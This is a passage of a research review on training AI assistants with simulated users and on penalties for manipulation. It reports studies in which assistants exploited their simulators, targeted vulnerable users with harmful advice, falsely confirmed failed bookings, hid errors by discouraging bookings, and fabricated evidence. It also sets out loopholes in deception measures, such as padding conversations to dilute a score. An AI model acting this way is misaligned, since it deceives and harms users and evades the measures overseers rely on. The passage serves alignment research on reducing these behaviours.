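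Software given all of a user's messages is much better at telling simulated users from real ones. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, trained a separate classifier for each of 12 simulators to distinguish its messages from real ones. On average, the classifiers gave real users a 96.4% probability of being real. They gave UserLM-2.0, the researchers' own simulator, 9.4%, and gave language models prompted to act as users at most 0.6%.

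In an easier test, a conversation had to fool only one of three classifiers. UserLM-2.0 passed 71.8% of the time, and the best prompted model passed 10.2%. The opening message often shows that a user is simulated. Two prompted models gave 70% to 77% of the details of their request in the first message, while real users gave 56%.

The classifiers were far smaller than a modern assistant, so an assistant could probably learn to make the same distinction if training rewarded it for treating the two kinds of user differently. Better simulators would make this harder, but training them is also prone to overoptimization. When Gul and colleagues rewarded a simulator for fooling a classifier that they never updated, it reached the maximum reward within 75 steps by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns. That simulator passed the easier test only 11.3% of the time, compared with 42.0% for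 one trained with no reward for sounding natural. To prevent this, they retrained the classifier every 25 steps. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem and capped their reward, so that a reply gained nothing extra for seeming more human than the real reply.

Both studies tested only whether simulated users sound like real ones, not whether their beliefs change in the same way.

### Which errors distort the penalty

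A simulator's error matters only if it affects the user's final state and the baseline differently. For example, if a simulated customer is too keen on the annual plan both with and without the assistant, the distance between the two states may still be right.

Simulated users' eagerness can still make the penalty too low. Suppose a real customer writes "I'm busy" and would have left without the assistant, but it keeps them talking until they buy. A simulated customer who was never going to leave behaves much the same with or without the assistant, so the tactic looks harmless. The penalty would also be too low if it relied on complaints or satisfaction ratings, because simulated users complain too little and rate too generously. If simulated users are easily moved towards a belief but not away from it, the penalty would miss influence that moves real users away from it.

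Other errors make the penalty too high. If simulated users are swayed by mere repetition, the penalty will rise when an assistant states the same true fact twice. The extra interest that simulated customers show after a pitch could also make the penalty too high for an honest description of the plan, unless reading the pricing page makes them just as interested. If the developer also rewards the assistant for customers' interest, the reward for pitching will be too high as well, which counteracts the excess penalty.

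A simulator's error does little harm if it is the same proportion of the real effect for every tactic. If simulated users show 80% of each real effect, the developer can correct for this by raising the penalty's weight λ by a quarter. The average biases in PUPPET are at most three points, which is also small compared with the effects of individual tactics that a penalty is meant to detect.

The large errors about individuals in PUPPET may be mostly noise, which would average out over many users. Three of the four models made errors of about the same size in all six conditions, including the manipulative ones. The fourth, Llama, overestimated the changes when the assistant had a harmful incentive. But each manipulative condition mixed many tactics, so a model could have failed to predict the effect of one tactic without this showing in the results.

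Noise also makes the penalty worse at separating harmless replies from manipulative ones, because a distance counts errors in both directions as movement. Suppose each reading has a random, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 20 points, about the size of the errors in PUPPET. A harmless reply that changes nothing then gets an average penalty of 16 points, and a manipulative reply that moves people by 27 points gets 29, so the difference between them shrinks from 27 points to 13. Averaging four independent readings of the same simulated person before calculating the distance raises the difference to 19. More readings would bring it closer to 27, but they wouldn't correct a simulator that consistently underestimates the effect of a particular tactic.

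## Do assistants trained with simulated users learn to exploit them?

Several research groups have trained assistants with one simulated user and then tested them with a different one or with people. If an assistant has learned habits that work only on the simulated user it trained with, it should do worse in these tests. The groups rewarded task success or the quality of replies, and none penalised manipulation, so their results are only indirect evidence about a manipulation penalty.

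In each experiment, the simulated user's messages affected the reward, so training reinforced whatever drew helpful messages from the simulator, whether or not it would work on people. The same mechanism applies to a manipulation penalty, where exploitation is probably more likely than it was in these experiments, for two reasons. First, the simulator would also supply the measurement, whereas most of these experiments took the score from a separate judge model or an automatic check. Second, an assistant can honestly earn more reward by writing better blog posts, but in the meditation app the reward for sales favours tactics that the simulator doesn't detect.

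### A predictable simulator

In *LOGIGEN*, researchers at Baidu and Tsinghua University trained assistants to handle requests such as changing a booking. The assistant talks with a simulated customer and edits a database, which software then compares with the correct database. The customer's opinion of the assistant doesn't affect the score, but the customer's messages do, because a customer who volunteers a missing detail makes the task easier.

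To look for what they call "user-simulator hacking", the researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the customer both times. They changed only the simulator's *temperature*, which controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. At 0.1, the simulator nearly always chose the most likely words, so its replies were predictable and varied much less than at 1.0.

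In training, the assistant's reward rose faster and reached a higher level with the predictable simulator, set at 0.1, than with the one set at 1.0. The researchers then tested both assistants at intervals on an extended version of τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. The score of the assistant trained at 0.1 rose and then fell. On retail tasks, it peaked at around step 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the same test, that assistant's scores stayed high throughout. The assistant trained at 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other.

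A developer who looked only at the training reward would have picked the wrong assistant and trained it for too long. *LOGIGEN* attributes the decline to the assistant finding wordings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek. The curves fit that explanation, but they would look the same if the assistant had instead lost the ability to deal with customers who express themselves differently. A KL penalty might have limited the decline, but the standard training settings did not include one.

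Raising the simulated users' sampling temperature is an easy precaution, but it would help a manipulation penalty only against the exploitation of quirks in their phrasing, because it makes their wording more random without giving them new susceptibilities.

### Testing the assistants on people

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, with 3 billion parameters, varying only the user simulator. They kept the judge models, scoring instructions and training algorithm the same. They then gave the trained assistants to real users.

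All four simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest role-playing simulator invented the whole conversation from a short description of what the user wanted. Another started from a real person's opening message and invented the rest. A third was also given a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience or careless typing. The fourth was fine-tuned on about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT.

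Each simulated conversation lasted up to five exchanges. Two judge models then rated the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average was its reward. A training run used roughly 100,000 such conversations.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person worked with two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn they chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, which gave at least 450 choices per pair.

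| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-playing vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator vs plain role-playing | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator brought no detectable benefit, although the interval includes both a small gain and a small loss. People liked this assistant's thoroughness and polish, but often found it stiff and thought it used too many bullet points. Their comments suggest that it learned this style in training. They described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more attentive to the conversation.

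People tried only the assistant trained with the plainest role-playing simulator, and those trained with the more realistic versions might have done better. A different group of judge models compared each trained assistant with the untrained one on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks taken from real chats. The assistant trained with plain role-playing won 55.4% of comparisons. Using real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and also varying the simulated users' manners raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4%, so these two changes closed a little under half of the gap between plain role-playing and the fine-tuned simulator.

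The choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing, role play and editing. It made no significant difference in maths and coding, probably because the user's reaction doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. Manipulation depends heavily on how the user reacts, so a manipulation penalty is likely to be at least as sensitive to the choice of simulator as creative writing was.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator, by having it write single replies to real conversations. On WildBench, this assistant beat all three assistants trained with role-playing, winning 57% to 63% of comparisons, and roughly tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. The method has an advantage on WildBench because the benchmark also uses single replies to existing conversations. Even so, a poor simulator may be worse than none when the aim is good writing. For a manipulation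 penalty, single replies would be a poor substitute for simulated conversations because they can't show pressure that builds over several turns.

### Exploitation or failure to generalise?

An assistant's gains can disappear because it has learned to exploit its simulator, or because it has learned something real but too narrow. To investigate, Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with every simulator. They added a second fine-tuned simulator, which was trained on later chats with different ChatGPT models and had not been used to train any of the assistants. The scores below are out of 100. Each row is a simulator used for testing, and each column is an assistant.

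| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with plain role-playing | Trained with real openings | Trained with real openings and varied manners | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Real openings and varied manners | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
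| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the plain role-playing simulator scored 88.5 with that simulator and 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. Part of this 15.6-point drop occurred because the fine-tuned simulator is harder to work with, as the untrained assistant's score also fell, from 68.5 to 60.9. Training therefore raised the score by 20 points with the role-playing simulator and by 12 points, or 60% as much, with the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained about the same amount with that simulator (21.6 points) as with the second fine-tuned simulator (21.7).

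The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 with a role-playing partner it had not trained with. If the first assistant had found tricks that worked especially well on the role-playing simulator, we would expect it to beat the others there. This suggests that the first assistant mostly failed to learn things it would have learned from a more realistic partner. Suh and colleagues emphasise exploitation more, and attribute the high scores with role-playing partners to optimisation against a narrow range of simulator-specific behaviours. The table can't rule that out, since a trick and a real improvement may earn the same score, especially near the top of the scale.

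The two assistants scored only 0.2 points apart in conversations with the role-playing simulator, although people preferred one of them 57.3% of the time. A penalty computed from such a simulator could likewise be almost the same for an honest assistant and a subtly manipulative one.

Some of the remaining 12 points may come from fitting the judge models' preferences, since the cross-simulator tests used the same two judges as training. With new judges and tasks from real chats, the assistant beat the untrained one only 55.4% of the time, and with people it had no advantage. The tasks changed along with the judges, so this comparison doesn't isolate the judges' effect. The judges can't be the whole explanation, because the assistant that people did prefer had trained with the same judges.

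The experiment also wasn't designed to find a late decline like the one in *LOGIGEN*. Training lasted about 300 steps, with a small KL penalty, and the researchers kept the version from when the reward began to level off. Steps aren't comparable between such different set-ups, but with longer training, the gain that had disappeared might have become a loss.

Cross-simulator testing costs much less than a study with hundreds of people, and here it ranked the same assistant first. But the size of the gap depended on the test simulator. The strongest assistant trained with a role-playing simulator was only 1 point behind the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator when both were tested with the former's training simulator. The gap was 2.2 points with the fine-tuned simulator and 6 points with a second fine-tuned simulator. A developer who tested only with other role-playing simulators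 would have seen little difference. The test works best with a simulator that was trained on data from people and that the assistant didn't train with.

### Would a stronger model solve the problem?

To test whether role-playing simulators become realistic as language models improve, Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind their most elaborate role-playing simulator and, separately, changed the size of their fine-tuned simulator. The win rates are against the untrained assistant on WildBench.

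| Simulator | Underlying model | Win rate of the trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 14 billion parameters | 61.3% |
| Role-playing | 14 billion, newer and more capable | 60.0% |
| Role-playing | 32 billion, newer and more capable | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 7 billion | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 14 billion | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 32 billion | 75.0% |

The role-playing simulators did not differ significantly, but the largest fine-tuned simulator was clearly better than the two smaller ones. The researchers suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but no more like a typical user. Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate real users, and a larger model imitates them more closely.

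All of these models are small by current standards, but Phan and colleagues found a similar result when they compared GPT-5.5 with their own much smaller simulator. With unfamiliar user models, the assistant trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1 points, and the one trained with the small simulator averaged 29.5. The advantage ranged from 1.5 to 4.6 points, depending on the user model. They didn't test the assistants on people, so the comparison shows only that the second assistant's skills carried over better to other simulators.

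In their tests of the simulators, leading models seemed to have a good deal of knowledge about people but still conversed like assistants, which may be why capability isn't enough. These models were very good at keeping to a persona, with GPT-5.5 scoring 99.3 out of 100, and they did better than the small purpose-built simulator on a separate test of social simulation. They were worse at behaving like a user over a whole conversation. Claude Opus 5 scored 69.5 for how it exchanged information and 72.5 for pacing, compared with about 91 on both for the purpose-built simulator.

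So better models alone probably won't solve the problem, but better models trained on human data might reduce it. When Suh and colleagues compared simulated messages with real ones, they found that simulators tended to produce better assistants if they matched people's message lengths and stopped when people would have stopped. Matching people's capitalisation or word length made no clear difference, so developers can't assume that any resemblance to people will help. The role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation, which is a serious fault in a simulated customer who is supposed to be able to leave.

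The human data for a manipulation penalty would also have to include what people thought. Phan and colleagues used one such dataset, ThoughtTrace, in which users explain why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies. This is closer to what a penalty needs than ordinary chat logs, although users can report only what they notice.

Fine-tuning the simulator doesn't always give a large advantage over having a model role-play the user. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with several simulators and measuring the share of WildBench checklist items its replies satisfied. That share rose from 28.8% to 39.8% with a role-playing simulator and to 40.6% with a fine-tuned one. When Suh and colleagues trained an assistant of the same size, the share rose from 33.5% to 37.8%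 with a comparable role-playing simulator that used real opening messages, and to 42.9% with the fine-tuned one. The two groups used different simulators and judges, and Naous and colleagues rewarded each reply instead of the whole conversation. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered.

In some of their runs, Naous and colleagues used the simulator's own ratings as the reward, which is the set-up closest to a simulated-user penalty. The simulator privately rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after each reply, and training maximised the average rating. Assistants trained with the role-playing simulator satisfied 40.5% of checklist items, and those trained with a simulator fine-tuned to produce ratings satisfied 41.4%. Both did about as well as assistants trained with a separate judge, so there was no sign that they had learned to get high ratings for poor replies.

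On a separate set of conversations, the simulators' ratings correlated only weakly with those of real users (0.24 for the role-playing simulator and 0.38 for the fine-tuned one). A crude measure can evidently guide training when the easiest way to get a higher rating is to write a better reply. It could fail in the meditation app, where misleading a customer may be easier.

### Declines and vanished gains

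In two of these experiments, an outcome got worse. In *LOGIGEN*, performance with an unfamiliar user peaked and then fell during training. In the document-editing experiment by Wang and colleagues, the trained assistant did worse than the untrained one.

The editing assistant, a 4-billion-parameter model, trained with a 7-billion-parameter model prompted to act as a user. The score measured how closely the final document matched a target text. Training lowered the score from 32.2 to 26.1, and the assistant's output grew from about 2,500 to 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because the scores are averages of three runs that varied by only one or two points. Training with a fine-tuned simulator instead raised the score to 34.6.

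The simulator's agreement alone can't have earned the assistant any reward, because the reward also came from comparing the document with the target, though Wang and colleagues blame the simulator's agreeableness. The researchers observed that prompted simulators sometimes give away the correct answer too early, and an assistant could come to depend on that. This would be similar to the extra hints suspected in *LOGIGEN*, but the scores don't prove it in either case. The fine-tuned simulator had learned from a larger language model playing the user, so its success isn't evidence for training simulators on human data.

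Neither of these experiments tested its assistants on people. Suh and colleagues did, and found that the gain disappeared with real users, though in their automated tests it only shrank. None of the three experiments shows real users worse off than they would have been with the untrained assistant. The closest case is the shopping assistant in *RLHS* that left real shoppers with unsuitable products. This happened mainly because the simulated customer was asked for feedback too early, and a perfectly realistic customer asked at the same moment could have made the same mistake.

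## What happened when manipulation or deception was penalised in training?

Four experiments published between 2024 and 2026 come closer to a manipulation penalty, because the researchers tried to suppress deception or manipulation in conversations with simulated people. Each reduced at least some of the behaviour measured. Only one tested its trained assistants on real people, and it changed when a simulated customer gave feedback instead of using a penalty.

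### Filtering out harmful conversations

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained assistants to please simulated users. The main assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had ordinary safety training. The same model played most of the users and rated the replies from their point of view. The users talked about personal problems, booked tickets, or asked about politics or whether to try something risky.

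In each round of training, the researchers used the highest-rated 1/16 of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated 1/16 as bad ones. The reward did not penalise manipulation.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the assistant learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. In the booking conversations, it learned to say that the booking had gone through when the booking tool had returned an error that the user couldn't see.

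Real therapy users would not all reward such advice, so the researchers made most of the simulated ones independent-minded people who preferred sound advice. The rest were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else appropriately. It could tell them apart by details of their background, even when the researchers stopped describing them as gullible.

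This kind of targeting would be hard to see in an average penalty. If an assistant's actual manipulation is 0.8 for the vulnerable 2% of users and 0.05 for everyone else, the average is 0.065, close to 0.05. A penalty on each conversation could still discourage the targeting, but only if the simulated population includes vulnerable people and the simulator captures how the assistant affects them.

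Training often left scores on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) unchanged, so these tests didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained assistant scored the same as the original. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

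The researchers also asked some of the trained models to write out their reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading it would not have been a reliable check.

To prevent the harm, Williams and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. In one version it answered yes or no, in another it applied a list of principles, and in a third it rated harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. A fourth version reused the rejected conversations as bad examples. This comes closest to a penalty because it makes the rejected behaviour less likely instead of only leaving it out of training. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

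In the booking conversations, filtering made the manipulation subtler. The assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and began talking users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would soon have discovered a false confirmation but might never have recognised the weather remark as a way of hiding an error.

GPT-4o-mini missed this tactic as a filter but detected it in the evaluation, where the researchers already knew what to look for and so could ask specifically about attempts to discourage booking. This is a clear example of one of the four routes to a lower penalty, using a tactic that the measure doesn't detect.

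The filter failed differently in the therapy and political conversations, where it recognised most of the harmful replies but the assistant still learned to produce them. The training data contained only borderline replies that the filter had accepted, but the slightly more harmful ones tended to get higher ratings, and the assistant went further in the same direction. A penalty might handle this better, because it would lower the score of extreme replies when they appeared. It would still need to measure mild manipulation accurately, or training would keep pushing the assistant towards the level of manipulation at which the penalty begins.

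Williams and colleagues didn't use real participants because of cost and ethics. Their conversations had only one or two replies from the assistant. They tried up to ten replies, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much, so the study provides little evidence about pressure that builds up slowly.

The models are two years old, and the largest had 27 billion parameters, but later work still gives reason for concern. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned strategies to get better prices from suppliers. Other researchers have since moved from filtering conversations to penalising deception in the reward.

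### A penalty based on the listener's beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues built the closest existing version of a penalty computed from a simulated user. They trained a seller to persuade a buyer to view a house. A language model played the buyer, which had private preferences and was not told to be suspicious. The house's five possible features were a large size, a garage, a quiet neighbourhood, a basement and a backyard.

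Their score, *belief misalignment*, measures how much further from the truth the buyer is after the conversation than before it:

*S* = (*d*(end) − *d*(start)) / *n*

Here *d* is the distance between the buyer's beliefs and the facts, and *n* is the number of messages the seller sends. If every belief is a yes or no, *d* is the number of features the buyer is wrong about. A language model estimates the buyer's beliefs from the conversation.

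In one example, a buyer first believes that a house has all five features. It has no garage or basement, so the buyer is wrong about two features and *d* is 2. The seller discloses both facts over three messages, and the buyer ends with no mistakes. The score is (0 − 2)/3, or about −0.67, which correctly marks the seller as honest. An earlier measure based only on belief change gives this seller a high score for deception.

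The score can also detect deception that contains no false statement. In another example, a customer asks a support agent whether a laptop has a touchscreen. It doesn't, but the agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel" and changes the subject. By the end, the customer is wrong about three of the laptop's five features. The belief score is high even though the count of deceptive statements is zero.

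Because the score subtracts the starting distance, it misses manipulation that keeps an existing mistake in place, as in the refund conversation in the meditation app. The seller can also offset a lie with honest corrections. If it corrects two mistakes and plants a new one, the buyer becomes more accurate overall, so the score goes down.

Dividing by the number of messages creates another loophole. A seller who plants one false belief in two messages scores 0.5. If the same seller adds eight messages of small talk, the score drops to 0.1, although the buyer is just as misled. A developer could close it by using the total change instead of the average per message.

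Training against the score lowered it considerably. The results below are from held-out conversations about houses, with the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. KTO and PPO are two training algorithms.

| Training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Task reward only (KTO) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Less deception only (KTO) | 0.39 | 0.28 |
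| Both (KTO) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Less deception only (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues emphasise that the fall from 0.49 to 0.11 is a 77.6% reduction, but that percentage depends on where the rescaled score has its zero. Before rescaling, the score is negative whenever the buyer's beliefs improve, and in the house task it usually lay between −1 and 0.5. Zero on the rescaled range therefore doesn't mean "no deception", so 77.6% isn't the share of deception that disappeared.

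The table also shows that this was an easy test of the penalty. Training on the task reward alone lowered the task reward from 0.53 to 0.40, so it didn't produce a better seller, whereas in the meditation app a penalty would have to restrain an assistant that is steadily getting better at selling. The run with the largest reduction is also labelled as minimising deception, not as combining that with the task. The run labelled as combining the two reached 0.29.

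Even so, training seems to reduce deception more dependably than asking for honesty. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to be honest about the house, its deception score rose from 0.68 to 0.75. Fine-tuning a smaller model on a filtered set of conversations lowered its score to 0.25 and left its task reward at 0.52, so a penalty wasn't the only way to reduce deception substantially.

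The only people who took part were twenty outside annotators, who rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 conversations across four tasks. Their ratings correlated with belief misalignment at 0.79 and with the earlier measure of belief change at 0.74, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few conversations. Because the annotators hadn't dealt with the seller themselves, their ratings show that belief misalignment matches what observers call deception, but not that it measures how far a real buyer would be misled.

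The annotators also rated conversations from the general comparison of models, which did not include the sellers trained against the score. As in the three-style example, a measure can match people's ratings well before training and poorly afterwards. The only published results for the trained sellers are the task reward and the score that training had lowered. Human ratings of these sellers, or even the study's other deception measures, would have helped to show whether they had become more honest.

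The range of possible deception was also narrow. A seller could mislead the buyer about only five listed features, and Abdulhai and colleagues deliberately left out connections between them. This excluded cases such as a buyer who is truthfully told that a house has many bathrooms and wrongly infers that it also has many bedrooms. The researchers acknowledge that their measures may miss manipulative framing and strategic ambiguity, and that belief misalignment can be too low when the listener is sceptical and hard to persuade.

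### Asking for feedback after the outcome

A developer can also remove the incentive to deceive without measuring deception. Liang and colleagues did this with *hindsight simulation*, in which the simulated customer judges the service only after learning the outcome.

The customer makes two shopping trips, each ending with a choice of one of three products or none. The customer then compares the trips and says which shop gave better service. Training makes the assistant more likely to behave like the shop the customer preferred.

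Hindsight feedback helps because it is based on what the customer knows after the purchase rather than what they believed when buying. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1. A customer who is 50% sure that a television is suitable values it at 0. If the assistant falsely says it is suitable and the customer becomes 95% sure, the expected value rises to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An assistant trained on immediate feedback therefore gets a higher reward by lying. With hindsight feedback, the customer rates the service after learning that the television is unsuitable and worth −1 to them, however convincing the assistant was.

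The difference was large in simulation. Llama-2-7B was the assistant, and a 70-billion-parameter model played the customer and simulated the outcomes. Ratings and true utility both range from −1 to 1.

| Training algorithm | Feedback | Customer's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
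| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO keeps generating new replies and scoring them. With immediate feedback, customers were slightly happier under PPO than under DPO, but their purchases were clearly worse. We would expect this if a method that explores more also finds more ways to exploit the feedback.

The simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate. When the small assistant model simulated them instead of the large one, the true utility under PPO was 0.12, still far better than −0.71. The assistant can't exploit errors in a simulation that is independent of the conversation.

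Hindsight training also led to far fewer regrets among the 200 people who tested the assistants. Their satisfaction at the time of purchase correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight-trained assistant but not for the one trained on immediate feedback, so these ratings were less informative for the assistant that led to more regrets.

Each shopper was given one of ten scenarios. They chose from set questions about a required feature and the price, and read answers that the assistant had generated in advance. The study therefore tests whether people are better off with more accurate product information, but not how they respond to guilt, flattery or pressure over many turns.

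Liang and colleagues also compared their simulated customer with people. Thirty people judged each of ten scenarios, and the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten. Its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are few. A simulator that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios in about 6% of such tests. Choosing between two shops is also much simpler than judging how far a particular remark changed someone's mind.

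The method can fail to penalise false statements about products the customer doesn't buy. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $770 model and a $950 model both had them, but the hindsight-trained assistant said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it and paid $180 too much. In this version of the method, customers learned only whether the product they had bought met their requirement, so the false statement did not lead to a bad experience. Showing the customer all the products afterwards would have exposed it.

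Some consequences also appear only after a simulation ends. Liang and colleagues prove a bound on how much a simulation of *N* further steps can miss. They assume that the simulated outcomes are correct, that the benefit at each step lies within a fixed range, and that each later step counts for less by a factor γ. The simulation then misses at most γ^(*N*+1) of the largest possible total difference. If a step is a month and γ is 0.9, simulating one month ahead could miss up to 81% of that difference, and simulating a year ahead up to 25%.

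### A charge for each manipulative tactic

Wei and colleagues published the most recent of the four experiments in October 2026. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A language model acts as the prosecutor and has three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. After each turn, the juror gives a probability of guilt between 0 and 1. Every case has a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers can check whether the prosecutor has made something up.

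The prosecutors were two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, trained on 1,121 cases and tested on another 100. The researchers first rewarded them only for changing the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for using the right format. With a stubborn juror, who initially put the probability of guilt at 10%, training increased the average rise in that probability from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger.

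The prosecutors also became much less honest. The number of fabricated claims per case more than quadrupled, from about one to more than six with the stubborn juror. In one historical trial, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that wasn't in the evidence and video surveillance from a public house. The number of different manipulative tactics per case rose by more than 25%. The prosecutors also fabricated more when the researchers moved them to the house-selling task and a nutrition-advice task.

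Part of this increase comes from how the researchers set up the juror. They told it that the prosecutor may leave evidence out but that whatever the prosecutor reveals is true. A juror that follows these instructions has no reason to doubt an invented note. Real jurors or customers might be more suspicious, so the experiment doesn't show how well fabrication would work on people.

It does confirm that belief change alone can't distinguish manipulation from good argument. Across 8,800 conversations, the tactics most strongly associated with a higher final probability of guilt included misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe, but also logical argument and anchoring, both of which the researchers count as legitimate.

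The researchers therefore based the penalty on the prosecutor's words. An auditor, also a language model, checks each conversation for 11 forbidden tactics. Leaving out the format bonus, the reward is

belief at the end − belief at the start − 0.3 × (number of forbidden tactics used)

A juror who starts at 0.1 can move by at most 0.9, so the penalty for three forbidden tactics cancels the reward for even a complete success. The researchers trained with this reward for 200 steps. They also tried it on models they had first fine-tuned on clean arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable model.

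| Starting point | Fall in forbidden tactics, smaller / larger model | Gain in belief change, smaller / larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Told which tactics to avoid | 56.7% / 55.3% | 27.3% / 26.0% |
| Also fine-tuned on clean arguments | 72.1% / 60.5% | 31.0% / 48.5% |

Wei and colleagues don't say whether the 56.7% and 55.3% are measured against the model before training or one trained without the penalty. Either way, the prosecutors trained with the penalty became more persuasive than they had been at the start, but by much less than those trained without it. Clean examples helped because they gave the models legitimate arguments to build on, but without a penalty, most of this benefit disappeared during training.

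The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. Coercive tactics include threats, impersonating an authority and telling the juror what probability to adopt. Distortion includes false information and misrepresenting real evidence. One possible reason is that distortion helps more with a juror who takes all evidence as true. Another is that the auditor marks each tactic only as present or absent, so inventing six pieces of evidence incurs the same 0.3 penalty as inventing one. Penalising each false claim separately would remove the incentive to add more after the first.

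Two other remedies had little effect. Before training, telling the models which tactics to avoid reduced their use of those tactics by 6.2% and 13.8%, but the models soon returned to them in training when the reward depended only on belief. Some listed the forbidden tactics correctly in their reasoning and then used them anyway.

The researchers also trained the models to recognise invented evidence. This seemed promising because ordinary persuasion training had made them worse at it, especially when they played the prosecutor. After the extra training, their accuracy was close to perfect, but they used nearly as many forbidden tactics as before. Evidently, a model can identify a fabrication when asked and still produce one when that earns a higher reward.

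The main weakness of the experiment is that the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, flagged tactics during training and supplied the main evaluation. If it tended to miss a certain kind of distortion, training would favour that distortion and the evaluation would miss it too. The fall of about 56% could then come partly from a shift to distortion that this model fails to detect.

The researchers asked doctoral students to review the auditor's verdicts on 30 conversations, and the students agreed with 95% of them (Cohen's kappa = 0.81). But the conversations came from four model versions, two from before training and two from step 100 of training with the penalty, while the headline results are from step 200. The sample would therefore not show any blind spot in the auditor that the prosecutors learned to exploit after step 100. The students also saw the auditor's verdicts before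 giving their own, which can make people more likely to agree.

When a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later played the stubborn juror, the trade-off between persuasion and forbidden tactics looked similar. This suggests that the prosecutors hadn't just learned to persuade one particular juror. Changing the juror doesn't test the penalty in the same way, because the penalty depends on the auditor, not the juror. A second auditor from another company would have been a more useful check.

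The list of forbidden tactics also omits time pressure, compliments, scarcity and appeals to guilt or fear, which the researchers treat as legitimate. An assistant would therefore lower its penalty if it made customers feel guilty instead of inventing facts. In the meditation app, the auditor would probably flag the midnight deadline because it is false. But the remark that serious people choose the annual plan could pass as social proof, which is permitted.

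In other respects, this penalty is more robust than one based on a simulated user's answers. The auditor has the full list of evidence, so it can catch a false claim even if the juror believes it. A simulated customer who doesn't know the price of a subscription can't catch a false claim about it. The meditation company could check the assistant's factual claims against its records and use simulated customers only for effects that the records don't cover.

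### From the penalty to people

A manipulation penalty works only if training lowers the measured manipulation, the reduction also appears on a measure that training didn't use, and real people are manipulated less as a result. No published experiment appears to have tested all three with a penalty computed from a simulated user. Liang and colleagues tested with real people, but they changed the feedback instead of adding a penalty, and they used product facts that were easy to check. Wei and colleagues list their reliance on simulated jurors as a limitation.

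| Study | Result in simulation | Check with another simulator or measure | People's check on the measure | Effect of the trained assistant on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Filtering reduced some harm but led to subtler tactics in booking | Public benchmarks often missed the harm | None | Not tested |
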